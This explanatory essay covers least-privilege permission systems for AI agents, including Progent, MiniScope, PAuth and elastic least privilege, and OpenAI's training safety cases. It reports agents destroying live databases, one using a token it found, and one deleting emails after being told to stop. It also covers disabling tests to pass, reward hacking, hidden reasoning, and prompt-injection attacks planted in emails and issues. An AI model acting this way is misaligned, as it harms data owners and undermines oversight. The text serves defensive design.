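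Proving good behavior takes much more work. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for subverting safeguards, whether strong tests bring out such behavior, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Even if Apollo looks hard and finds no subversion, that won't guarantee that a model will never attempt it.

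All this is a good reason not to use the agent's dispositions as the only protection. But they affect what happens even when nobody can measure them well. A company that ignores them because they are uncertain is still, in effect, relying on its agent to behave well wherever its permissions allow harm.

### Combining the layers

Most people who hold this view therefore want both alignment and outside safeguards. OpenAI describes three safeguards meant to reinforce each other. Alignment makes harmful or unauthorized actions less likely, security measures limit what a model can reach, and monitoring detects trouble so that people can respond. Qinghua Lu, a member of a United Nations scientific panel on AI, told Hindustan Times that assurance has to cover "both the AI itself and the system around it". Kapoor and Narayanan also want better alignment and stronger outside safeguards, according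 to The Indian Express, although they would spend additional money on control first.

With the GitHub assistant, permissions and dispositions can each make up for a failure of the other. If the assistant tries to delete a repository, a read-only token stops it. If an administrator has mistakenly left a more powerful token on the machine, a well-disposed assistant reports it instead of using it.

OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and says that alignment and system-level controls become increasingly important as models gain broader access. This makes sense, since a company can cut a training run off from the internet but can't do the same to an agent that has to work with a customer's email.

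The probability that a harmful workaround succeeds is the probability that the agent attempts one, multiplied by the probability that the boundary fails to stop it. If an agent attempts one in 1% of tasks and the boundary fails to stop 1% of attempts, a harmful workaround succeeds in 1 task in 10,000. But the two layers give much less protection than they appear to if the same thing makes both fail. For example, if the agents that make attempts are also good at finding gaps, the boundary might fail to stop half of the attempts, which would raise the figure to 1 task in 200.

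Training could be one such cause. The former OpenAI employee in DT Next describes today's models as relentless problem solvers that companies train to find the most effective path to a solution. Such training may make a model both more inclined to look for a way past an obstacle and better at finding one. The essay also reports allegations that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra in a way that could make it harder for researchers to find evidence of deception. OpenAI's chief scientist said the techniques were limited in scale. If training did teach a model to hide incriminating reasoning, that habit would cause testers to overrate its alignment and monitors to miss its misbehavior.

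A shared credential can have a similar effect. According to *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* in The New Indian Express, agents in one of the 2026 incidents gained administrator access to a research cluster and also obtained the credentials for its monitoring tool. An error in a company's records can also have this effect. If somebody has labelled a live database as a test copy, the administrator may give the agent permission to delete it, and a careful agent may do so in good faith.

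Engineers can remove some of these connections by keeping the monitoring tool's credentials where the agent's account can't reach them and by storing records in a form that nobody can alter later. It's harder to remove the connection between wanting a way past an obstacle and being able to find one, because the persistence that makes an agent useful contributes to both.

OpenAI's leaders have since argued that even ideal dispositions might not be enough. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, says that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman think a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They propose that companies show their safeguards are adequate before their models cross each set capability threshold.

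### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

Companies in other industries already use safety cases to present evidence about several safeguards together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case has to explain why the safeguards are sufficient together, so it's a natural place to examine whether they could fail together.

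OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, says that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks and strengthening whatever behavior scores well. Ideally, OpenAI would like the documentation to amount to a safety case, but it calls that an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

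The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring together. OpenAI calls alignment training the first line of defense, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for reward hacking, which means earning a high score by unintended means, and should penalize attempts to exploit the training environment. To test containment, they should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes with partly trained versions of the new model and look for weaknesses in every service the model could reach. They should also monitor runs live and keep tamper-proof records.

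Some of the guidelines address the problem of shared causes. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model penalized in training for its reasoning may learn to hide that reasoning from the monitors. People also have to be able to stop a training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, says that several senior managers should each have a veto over training, and that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

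These guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, not deployment, so they don't cover what permissions a company should give a coding assistant. OpenAI proposed them for its own work and was still developing a framework to put them into practice when it published them.

Mowshowitz thinks carrying them out in full would be a large improvement, but doubts they would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at misaligned behavior as an incident even if something prevented it. A blocked attempt shows what the agent may do wherever the boundary has a gap, and the company can learn this before any harm occurs. A company that cares only about enforcement could miss this and treat the attempt as a success because the boundary held.

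## The case for permissions fitted to each task

A coding assistant may summarize issues, repair a build and set up a new repository in a single day. A fixed set of permissions that covers all three tasks gives the assistant more access than it needs for any one of them, and a set that fits one task stops it from doing the others. Many security researchers conclude that least privilege is the right principle but that people apply it too early, before they know what the agent will have to do.

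According to Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, companies usually set up an agent once, with every tool its role might need, and the agent holds all of them during every task. Noyan would rather fit the credentials to each task.

Fixed permissions are often too broad even for the tasks their designers had in mind. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail, comparing the permissions each connector requests with the fewest its tools need. Six connectors requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector had tools only for reading mail, but its permissions also let it change and delete mail. They covered 50 Gmail operations when 32 would have been enough.

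Fitting permissions to tasks also partly answers the objection that a permission check doesn't account for what an action is for. The policy for removing a dropped feature's tests can let the GitHub assistant delete test files, while the policy for repairing a build can forbid it. The check still doesn't assess the purpose of each action, but the person or system that wrote the policy took the task's purpose into account.

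### From a request to a checked call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025; revised May 2026) follows one request through such a system. A user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week".

1. A language model reads the request and the list of available tools, and writes a policy. At this point the agent only has to find the email, so the policy allows a search for that sender and subject and nothing else.
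2. The agent calls the search tool. Ordinary code outside the model compares the tool's name and arguments with the policy and lets the call through. It would block any call that no rule allows.
3. The email turns out to be a to-do list that asks for a summary of recent mail in the user's Slack, a workplace chat service. The language model proposes a wider policy that also allows reading mail, looking up the user's Slack name and posting there. Because this adds permissions, it needs approval.
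4. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice". The model proposes to allow messages to that name only. This takes permissions away, so the system applies it without asking anyone.
5. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the agent obeys, the code blocks the call, because no rule allows sending email. If the planted text also fools the model that writes the policy, that model may propose a rule that allows it, but the rule still needs approval.

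The language model therefore only proposes rules. A new policy *P′* counts as narrower than the old policy *P* if it allows no tool call that *P* didn't. Formally, *A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*), where *A*(*P*) is the set of all tool calls that *P* allows, so an unchanged policy also counts as narrower. Any other change counts as an expansion, even one that removes ten permissions and adds one. Progent compares the policies with an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether a logical formula holds for every possible value of its variables. This works because the rules are formal conditions on arguments, such as "the recipient equals alice".

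Shi and colleagues prove that the set of allowed calls can't grow between approvals, a property they call monotonic confinement. But if the first policy is too broad, the agent can make calls the task doesn't need, and no one has to approve an expansion first.

Agent software often lacks the check in step 2. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, a 2026 audit of agent frameworks, found that they commonly let developers choose an agent's tools but, by default, don't authorize each tool call.

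### How well Progent worked in tests

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of tasks with planted instructions. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and ASB has ten kinds of agent and five attack templates. GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the permission policies. To simulate a careless user, the researchers automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions.

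On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, Progent reduced the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent finished about as many of its users' tasks as without it.

Most of the protection came from the first policy, which the model writes before it has seen any outside text. This is why the system stopped so many attacks even though it approves every expansion. With the first policy and no updates, 2.5% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, none did. But that person was taking part in a security experiment, and someone with other work to do may not look as closely.

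Progent also helped models that already resisted planted instructions. It cut the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 4.8% to 0.3% for Meta-SecAlign-70B, whose developers had trained it to resist such attacks. These results support combining Progent with a resistant model, but the two defenses may not fail independently. Progent removed about 97% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o and about 93% of those on the other two models. The difference is small and based on few attacks, but it could arise if attacks that fool a resistant model also tend to look legitimate to the model that writes the policy.

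*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, a critique from March 2026, objected that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies, and that its updates might loosen restrictions when a tool returns malicious text. The revised version of Progent requires approval for each expansion of permissions, which answers the second objection if the approver is careful, but the first still applies.

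Progent doesn't cover misuse of permissions the task needs, or attacks that only change what the agent tells its user. It can be installed without changing the agent, but then it can't check the agent's built-in tools, which for a coding agent may include the command line.

### Choosing among the permissions a service already offers

Progent needs new rules for each task, while Zhu and colleagues' system, MiniScope, uses permissions that services have already defined. Gmail, Slack and many other services support OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without sharing the password. Each service divides its operations into scopes, such as reading mail or managing calendars.

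MiniScope arranges these scopes in a hierarchy. If one scope allows everything another allows and more, it goes above the other. The agent submits a plan listing the calls it wants to make, and a solver looks for the set of scopes that covers them all at the lowest total cost. A scope's cost depends on how many operations it allows. The solver minimizes Σ cost(*v*)·*x*ᵥ, where *x*ᵥ is 1 if the set includes scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't. The solver is useful because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can each be authorized by more than one scope.

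MiniScope then prompts the user to approve any scopes the agent doesn't yet have, whether once, for the session, or permanently. It gives the agent a session token, never the user's real credential, which MiniScope substitutes after checking the call. This removes one opportunity for workarounds, since the agent can't copy the real credential and use it elsewhere.

MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions for the agent's plan, which may not be the smallest set for the user's task. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reply to an email that contains a planted request to delete the email afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope determines that the new plan needs full access to Gmail. The user, who only wanted a reply, has a chance to notice. If an agent planned a workaround of its own, MiniScope would likewise request exactly the permissions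 the workaround needed, and whether it went ahead would depend on the user's answer.

There may also be no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, a paper from October 2026, points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their solution is unique. Suppose the GitHub assistant could deliver a correction either by writing to the repository or by emailing the maintainer. Either permission would be enough, and neither includes the other. Counting the operations each permission allows would settle the choice, but the count is a poor measure of harm, since deleting a mailbox and listing its folders are one operation each.

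Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real services, using requests made up by a language model. They compared its choices with those of language models given the same plans and a list of which scopes allow which operations. The commercial models found the smallest set of scopes 70–83% of the time, and the open-source models 20–34%. This is good evidence for using a solver once the calls are known. The evaluation didn't measure how many attacks succeeded or how many tasks the agent finished. MiniScope also isn't designed to stop misuse within a scope, so an agent that may send mail can send it to the wrong person.

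### Checking the values in each call

A scope that allows bank transfers usually doesn't specify the amount or the recipient. An administrator could set a limit of $500, but that would still allow an agent asked to pay $100 to pay $499. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes PAuth, a system in which the user's request authorizes the calls needed to carry it out, with the right values.

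In one example, a user asks an agent to check a Citi credit card balance and, if it is over $1,000, to pay a quarter of it from a Chase account. The user signs the request so that the agent can't change it. Chase's server uses a language model to translate the request into simple code, and ordinary software then extracts a description of the one transfer Chase should expect. That transfer should go to Citi, equal a quarter of the balance, and happen only if the balance is over $1,000.

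Chase also needs to know the real balance, since the agent could make one up. Citi's server signs the balance together with a record of where it came from, and the agent passes both to Chase. If the signed balance is $1,200, Chase accepts a payment of $300. If the agent tries to pay $301 or pay somebody else, Chase asks the user.

To test PAuth, Sharma and colleagues adapted AgentDojo's tasks and added five shopping tasks, for a total of 100. They also wrote 634 tool calls that the tasks didn't warrant, by changing amounts or recipients, using other tools or skipping conditions. PAuth would have asked the user about all 634, which the researchers count as blocking them. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks went through without a question. All 100 did after the researchers clarified the requests that needed it.

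The 29 others are better evidence about everyday use than the 634 blocked calls. PAuth compares values exactly, so once its description of a task is right, it will reject a changed amount. The hard part is getting the description right. One of the original requests was to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to "the necessary channels", with the details in someone's message. The clarified version includes her name, her email address and two channels. People often use an assistant to avoid looking up such details.

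The agent can look up details missing from the user's request and propose a clearer version for the user to sign. But it may copy an attacker's address from a contacts file into that version, and the user has to catch the error before signing. Sharma and colleagues assume that users review every request carefully and that the final wording is unambiguous.

PAuth works best when software can calculate each value from the request and from data that servers have signed. But nobody can calculate the corrected code for a broken build from the words "fix the build". PAuth marks such values as unpredictable and asks the user, so it would probably ask about every change to the code. It also requires the services involved to read the user's request and either run a language model or rely on a trusted intermediary that does.

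### Elastic least privilege

These checks don't determine how long the agent keeps a permission. *CreepScope*, a 2026 study of permissions that outlast their use, distinguishes authorizing each call from maintaining least privilege over a permission's whole lifetime. An agent may have a good reason to use write access once, then still have that access an hour later when it reads text written by a stranger.

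Under elastic least privilege, which Parkinson and colleagues proposed in October 2026, an agent starts with a small *baseline* of permissions. It can request more within an *envelope*, the most it may hold unless its owner changes the policy. The organization's security staff set a *ceiling* that rules out some operations and combinations altogether. Extra permissions are *leases* that expire, after at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing in their example. Holding leases, but not baseline permissions, uses up a *budget* that refills over time. If the budget runs out, the agent loses everything above its baseline.

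The cost per minute is

*cost* = *s* × Σ (*h* × *w*),

with the sum taken over all the extra permissions the agent holds. The weight *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or other people's access. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time.

The multiplier *s* rises as the session approaches the dangerous combination of untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change things. It equals 1/(1 − *φ*), where *φ* is the share of these three properties the session has already had. The value of *s* is 1 with none of them, 1.5 with one, and 3 with two. The price would be infinite with all three, but the system refuses the third before calculating any price.

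Parkinson and colleagues apply this to the assistant that has to repair a failing build in a public repository. Its baseline lets it read public issues, which strangers can write, so the session already has one risky property. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds a second risky property, because anyone can see what the assistant writes there, so the multiplier rises to 3 and applies to the reading permission as well.

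| Plan | Extra permissions held | Cost per minute | Minutes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read first | Read | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 6 | 9 |
| Then write | Read and write | 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3) ≈ 14 | 6 | 84 |
| Request both at the start | Read and write | 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 | 20 | 240 |

The surcharge *h* for making a second request six minutes after the first is 1.22. The careful plan comes to 93 units in total, against 240 for requesting both permissions at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes. Most of the reduction comes from giving the permissions back early. If the assistant requested both at the start but released them after 12 minutes, the total would be 144 units. Administrative access would add 27 units a minute in a session with two risky properties, before any surcharge, but it is not allowed under this example's ceiling.

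If the assistant now asked to read a private repository, it would add the third property, and the system would refuse however much of the budget remained. In a second example, an agent follows planted instructions to collect private code and publish it. The ceiling prevents the agent from publishing the code, but the budget only limits how much it collects, and it still gains access to eight private repositories.

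The budget is also fairly generous. It holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute, so an agent that starts with a full budget can use up to 900 units in an hour. By the formula, holding write access to the public repository for that hour, with two renewals, would use about 615 units. The agent could easily keep access for the full hour, although it needs only seconds to overwrite a file.

A budget can still help limit accumulated access, which checks on single calls miss. Reading one customer's record may be part of the job, while reading all of them may not be, even if every call passes the check. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and identified limiting such accumulation as one of the main unsolved problems.

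Elastic least privilege is a proposal that nobody has evaluated. Parkinson and colleagues produced the example with a short simulation, using numbers they chose for illustration. They propose showing the agent what each permission would cost and what its unused permissions are costing, in the hope that it will choose cheaper plans. The ceiling and the budget would work even if the agent ignored these prices, provided that everything it can do goes through the system that issues its permissions. But the savings in the example depend on the agent responding to prices. Parkinson and colleagues say that agents might ignore the costs, or might save units by leaving the task unfinished. They suggest an experiment comparing agents with no price information, agents told to prefer fewer permissions, agents that see prices, and agents that see prices and have a real budget.

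### Deriving the right policy

In all these systems, a person or a program has to work out what a request allows, and nobody has a reliable way to do this when the request is ambiguous. "Fix the failing build" leaves open whether the assistant may update a library, change the build settings or edit a test. If the policy forbids editing tests, the assistant can't finish when the test itself is wrong. If the policy allows it, the assistant can again delete the test instead of fixing the bug, because a rule can limit which files the assistant edits but not whether the edits are good.

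A policy can draw on several kinds of information, each with a weakness. The user's words are usually trustworthy but leave things out. The files and messages the agent finds often fill the gaps, but an attacker may have written them. The agent's plan lists the exact calls, but the policy exists partly because people can't rely on the agent. Progent starts with the user's words and asks for approval if information found later requires more permissions. PAuth also uses the user's words and asks about anything they don't specify. MiniScope uses the agent's plan.

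*Authority Is Not a String*, a 2026 paper on coding agents, describes CapScope, which also sets its limits early. It predicts what a task will need and caps the agent's permissions before the agent has read any repository text or tool output. This keeps planted text from influencing the prediction, but it also means the prediction can't take into account the error message that would show which file is broken.

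Coding adds another difficulty because so much of the work goes through the command line. The command-line tool's only argument is a line of text, and a command that runs a project's tests will run whatever code those tests contain. A policy can allow or forbid the command but can't easily limit what the code does, so limiting the code also requires a sandbox or a narrow credential.

Sharma and colleagues argue that mistakes in deriving a policy will mostly cause unnecessary questions, because a wrong rule would have to match a wrong call exactly to let it through. This is persuasive for random errors, since a garbled account number is unlikely to match the one an attacker wants, but less persuasive for misunderstandings. If a user who knows two people called Sam asks an agent to "pay Sam back", the model that writes the policy and the model that runs the agent may well pick the same wrong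 Sam. The call would then match the policy and go through without a question.

### Wrongful refusals, interruptions and delay

A system that blocked every call would stop every attack, so designers of permission systems also have to report how much their system hinders its users. The published tests cover this unevenly.

A wrongful refusal occurs when the system blocks a call that the task needed. Task-success rates reveal only some of these refusals, because an agent may still finish the task in a worse way. The 29 requests that PAuth couldn't authorize in their original wording interrupt the user, but they aren't quite wrongful refusals because the user can still approve them.

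Such interruptions are themselves a drawback. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use with several kinds of user, and MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests. A user who always chose "always allow" soon stopped getting questions but gave up most of the protection. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates were expansions that needed approval. The two percentages aren't comparable, because one counts requests and the other counts updates, and a single task can have several updates. Shi and colleagues had also allowed harmless read-only tools from the start, which probably reduced the need for expansions.

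Whether owners can answer permission questions well matters more than how many they are asked. "Allow full access to Gmail?" is easy to read, but an owner can't tell from it that a stranger's email prompted the request. Parkinson and colleagues would build the question from facts the permission system already has, such as the task and the permissions requested, because planted text could influence the agent's explanation. They propose measuring how often owners approve malicious requests and how long they take to decide.

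MiniScope itself adds little delay. For tasks across several services, it raised the average time from 4.9 to 5.2 seconds, while having a language model choose the scopes took 20.5 seconds. These figures exclude the wait for the user's approval, which can easily be the longest delay, since an agent working overnight may have to wait until morning.

These results don't show which system is best, because each paper measures different things. A fair comparison would run the systems on the same tasks, with requests as people actually write them, and measure finished tasks, wrongful refusals, questions asked, waiting time and successful misuse.

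### Workarounds the agent starts itself

Most of the security tests use malicious instructions, but many workarounds happen without an attack. The check blocks any call that reaches it if the policy doesn't allow that call, whether or not an attack caused it. PAuth's 634 calls are useful evidence because Sharma and colleagues wrote them directly instead of relying on an attack to produce them.

Whether an unwanted action comes from a planted instruction or a workaround matters more when a person or model has to decide what the policy should allow. Planted instructions are often unrelated to the task, such as an instruction to forward the inbox during a summary, so a policy fitted to the task will usually not allow them. But a workaround helps with the task, so when an assistant fails to save a correction and asks for broader access to the repository, the request looks reasonable, and both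 a language model and a busy user may approve it.

Progent's failures on ASB support the same conclusion. Most of the attacks that got through used tools that seemed relevant to the user's task and had names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues think even people would struggle to identify these calls without knowing in advance which tools to trust. An agent's own workaround would often look just as legitimate, so the low attack rates in these tests may overstate how well the same policies would handle workarounds.

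The tests also largely leave out what an agent does after a refusal. Progent's default message gives the reason for the refusal and adds "Please try other tools or arguments and continue to finish the user task." This is sensible after an attack, because it returns the agent to its real work, but it encourages an agent that was already looking for a way past an obstacle to keep looking. Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, tells the agent not to work around a block. Progent would check the agent's next attempt only if it went through a tool Progent covers.

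A better test would leave out attackers and give agents legitimate tasks with ordinary obstacles, such as an expired token or a protected branch. Researchers could then count how often agents stop, ask for a wider policy, misuse a permission they already have, or try a route that the policy doesn't cover.

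## Do broader tasks leave less for permissions to forbid?

Least privilege can forbid only what a task doesn't need. A task that includes a smaller one needs at least as many permissions, and usually more. Some of the added permissions can allow serious damage.

### From a summary to a running service

The GitHub assistant could do three jobs of increasing breadth.

| Task | Permissions it needs | Damage they allow |
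|---|---|---|
| Summarize the open issues | Read the issues in one public repository | A false or misleading summary |
| Fix a failing build | Also read the build log, and read and write the code | Deleted tests, new bugs |
| Keep a service running | Also read live logs, deploy code, restart servers, change settings, repair the database | Outages, lost or exposed customer data |

The third task is also open-ended. If the disk fills up, the assistant may have to delete files, and if a certificate expires, it may have to issue a new one. The assistant's owner has to choose permissions for faults that haven't happened yet.

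Tasks often grow this way after people have set up the agent. Microsoft describes a common pattern on its security blog. A team gives an agent a "Reader" role because the work looks read-only, then asks it to fix the problems it finds. The agent now needs write access, even if the team grants nothing beyond that.

Permissions still forbid a lot in the third task. An assistant that looks after one service doesn't need the payroll system or other teams' code, and a narrow credential can keep it out of both. But within the service, most of the operations that could cause an outage might also end one.

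### Not knowing the route in advance

Suppose a build fails and nobody knows why. The assistant has to read the code and the build log whatever the cause, but what else it needs depends on what it finds.

| Cause | Further permissions | Total, with the two for reading |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in the code | Write to a branch, open a pull request | 4 |
| A faulty internal library | Read the package store, publish a package, withdraw a package | 5 |
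| An expired signing key | Read the build settings, change them, issue a key, restart the build machine | 6 |

To let the assistant finish without asking, the owner has to grant 2 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 11 permissions, but each of the three repairs uses at most 6. At least 5 permissions therefore go unused whatever the cause, and 7 go unused if the cause is a bug in the code.

The gap between the permissions an agent is granted and those it uses widens as the number of possible plans grows. If plan *i* needs *nᵢ* permissions, and all plans share the same *s* permissions but no others, covering every plan takes *s* + Σ(*nᵢ* − *s*) permissions. Ten plans that each need five permissions and share two would require 32, of which any one run would use five.

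The larger set also allows combinations that no plan calls for. Eleven permissions form 55 pairs, and 26 of those pairs appear in none of the three plans. One such pair is changing the build settings and opening a pull request. With both, an assistant that couldn't fix the bug could switch off the failing test in the settings, then propose code that passes.

The owner can avoid most of this by granting permissions in stages. The assistant starts with the two read permissions, finds the cause, and asks for the two, three or four permissions that the repair needs. It then holds no excess permissions, but it has to interrupt the owner once.

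An assistant that misdiagnoses the problem has to ask its owner for permissions more often. If it suspects the code, then the library and finally the key, it will interrupt the owner three times. It ends up with all 11 permissions if it keeps each group, but never holds more than 6 if it gives back each group before asking for the next. A system that asked about every permission separately could ask nine questions.

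Batching requests can reduce the interruptions. In an attack simulated by Parkinson and colleagues, the system combines an agent's requests for 22 private repositories into one question for the owner. Grouping the requests also makes it easier to see how odd they are, since the agent was only supposed to summarize issues.

But someone still has to answer the agent's request for more access, and a service that has stopped working can't wait for an answer the way a failed build usually can. Owners therefore have the strongest reason to grant every permission in advance when the task is broadest, as in keeping a service running, which is also when those permissions can do the most harm.

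### What read-only access allows

Even the reading stage of a task can lead to harm. Read access alone doesn't let an agent delete a database or break a build, but logs and settings files sometimes contain passwords and tokens. An agent that finds one can use it on any system that accepts it, and may then be able to delete a server.

Read access also matters because the agent may later use what it has read. Invariant Labs staged the GitHub attack described earlier with demonstration repositories. Only the last step, opening a public pull request, required write access. A token that could read every repository but write to none would have blocked that step, but the agent's context (the text the model works from) would still have contained both the private data and the planted instructions.

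Suppose the user then asked the same assistant to fix the build and gave it write access to the public repository. The assistant could publish what it had read in the private repositories, even if it no longer had access to them. Each grant would have matched its task, but together they would have allowed the leak.

The session-wide ban that Parkinson and colleagues propose would prevent this. In their simulation, it stops an agent from opening a public pull request about 15 minutes after losing access to the private repositories.

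Before the agent can safely be trusted to publish again, the owner has to discard its context and any memory or cached files. Helper agents it started inherit the restriction. A new session doesn't help if the task requires reading the same private material again. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that a trusted process could clean the material first and pass it to a separate session, but that process would have to recognize what is sensitive.

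Invariant Labs, which sells software for this purpose, suggests a simpler rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. That rule would have stopped the attack without affecting the summary. It works less well for broader tasks, because the code for a single service is often spread over several repositories.

Read-only access is therefore close to harmless if everything the agent can read is already public, but an agent that keeps a service running needs to read logs and settings that aren't public.

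### Destructive actions under valid credentials

Several agents have destroyed or tried to destroy data using credentials that the system accepted. These cases help show whether the damage came from permissions the task needed or from excess ones.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing an agent from Replit, whose tools build software from plain-language requests. According to Fortune (2025), which relied largely on Lemkin's posts, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did this during a freeze on changes to live systems, despite instructions not to proceed without approval. The agent later wrote that it had panicked, but a model can give a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect what caused its behavior.

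A credential limited to a development copy of the database would have prevented the deletion and let Lemkin continue building his app. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent in development should never have been able to delete live data, and the company introduced automatic separation of development and live databases. This works well while someone is building an app, but once the app is ready, a person or an agent still needs access to update the live database.

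An incident at Amazon in December 2025 is more disputed. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that four people familiar with the matter said Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Amazon blames a misconfigured role and says that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It also says the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions.

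These accounts are compatible. The role made the deletion possible, and the agent may still have chosen to delete the environment over a safer repair. A role without permission to delete the environment would have prevented the outage, but the published accounts don't describe the task well enough to tell whether Kiro could have finished it without that permission.

Deletion was part of the task when Alexey Grigorev, who runs a site for online courses, used Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud. Fortune (2026) reports that a setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. It should have removed only duplicates, but it erased the live course site, including a database with years of records. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev says the agent did this with a command in Terraform, a tool that creates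 and removes whole sets of servers and databases.

Forbidding deletion would have saved the site but stopped the cleanup. Permission to delete only the duplicates would have protected the site and allowed the cleanup, but someone would have had to identify the duplicates correctly, which the automation failed to do. Keeping the two websites in separate accounts would have been easier, because a credential for the new site then wouldn't have given access to the old one. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude had advised against combining them, but Grigorev thought separate setups weren't worth the trouble and cost.

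In April 2026 an agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, says the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using a token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says he didn't know it could delete anything.

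Crane claims that Railway, the company hosting the data, doesn't let customers limit what a token can do. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that the token had the broadest access and that narrower ones were available, although the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens he lists are limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but not to a particular task such as managing web addresses. The finer permissions he mentions are for outside apps that a user logs into through Railway.

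A token that could only manage web addresses would have prevented the deletion. It would also have left the agent stuck until someone fixed the credential problem, which is a minor drawback for a task in a test environment.

Another agent had access to the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records her report that the agent tried to delete emails although she had told it to ask for approval. By her account, it continued after she repeatedly told it to stop. Yue said the agent had lost the instruction during context compaction, in which software shortens the earlier part of a long session to make room for more. If the agent only had to suggest which emails to delete, read access would have been enough. A mail server would have enforced that limit even after the agent lost the instruction.

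Most of these incidents are weak evidence that least privilege fails for broad tasks. At Replit and PocketOS, and perhaps in Yue's inbox, the agent had or found access that its task didn't need. Grigorev's case supports the argument better, because the cleanup needed permission to delete. All five became public because something went wrong, so they don't show how often agents with similar access do the same work safely.

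### Permissions combined across agents

A company can keep each agent's permissions small by dividing a broad task among several agents. Suppose the GitHub assistant reads public issues and files tickets in the company's internal tracker, while a second agent reads those tickets and deploys fixes. The assistant can't deploy anything itself, but its tickets can lead the second agent to do so. An instruction that a stranger planted in a public issue could also reach the second agent through a ticket. Someone who reviewed each agent separately might miss this risk.

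Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that companies should ask what an agent's permissions allow when combined with those of every agent it can influence. He also points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the authority to approve someone else's access.

Parisel's method for finding risky combinations starts with a tree that has the company at the top, then its departments, projects and individual resources. The distance between two different resources is

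*distance* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1),

where *D* is the number of levels between the top of the tree and the smallest unit that contains both. The factor *F* ranges from 1 to 2 and is higher for more sensitive resources. Before applying it, the distance is 1/2 for resources in different departments, 1/8 for those in different projects of one department, and 1/32 for those in the same project.

The method then draws an arrow from one agent to another if two conditions hold. The agents must be able to message each other, or the second must be able to read something the first can write. Their permissions must also span a minimum distance that the company chooses. For agents connected by a shared resource, the span is the largest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read.

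In the example, the tracker might belong to the support department, while the second agent also reads server logs that belong to engineering. The span is then at least 1/2, so a threshold of 1/4 produces an arrow. Parisel counts everything that the second agent and any agents further along the arrows may do as part of the assistant's "effective autonomy".

This method helps people decide which combinations to examine, and Parisel says that an arrow doesn't prove any influence or flow of data. The method may also flag too many combinations. If dozens of agents from different departments use the same tracker, a low threshold would connect nearly all of them, and the company would learn little about where to start.

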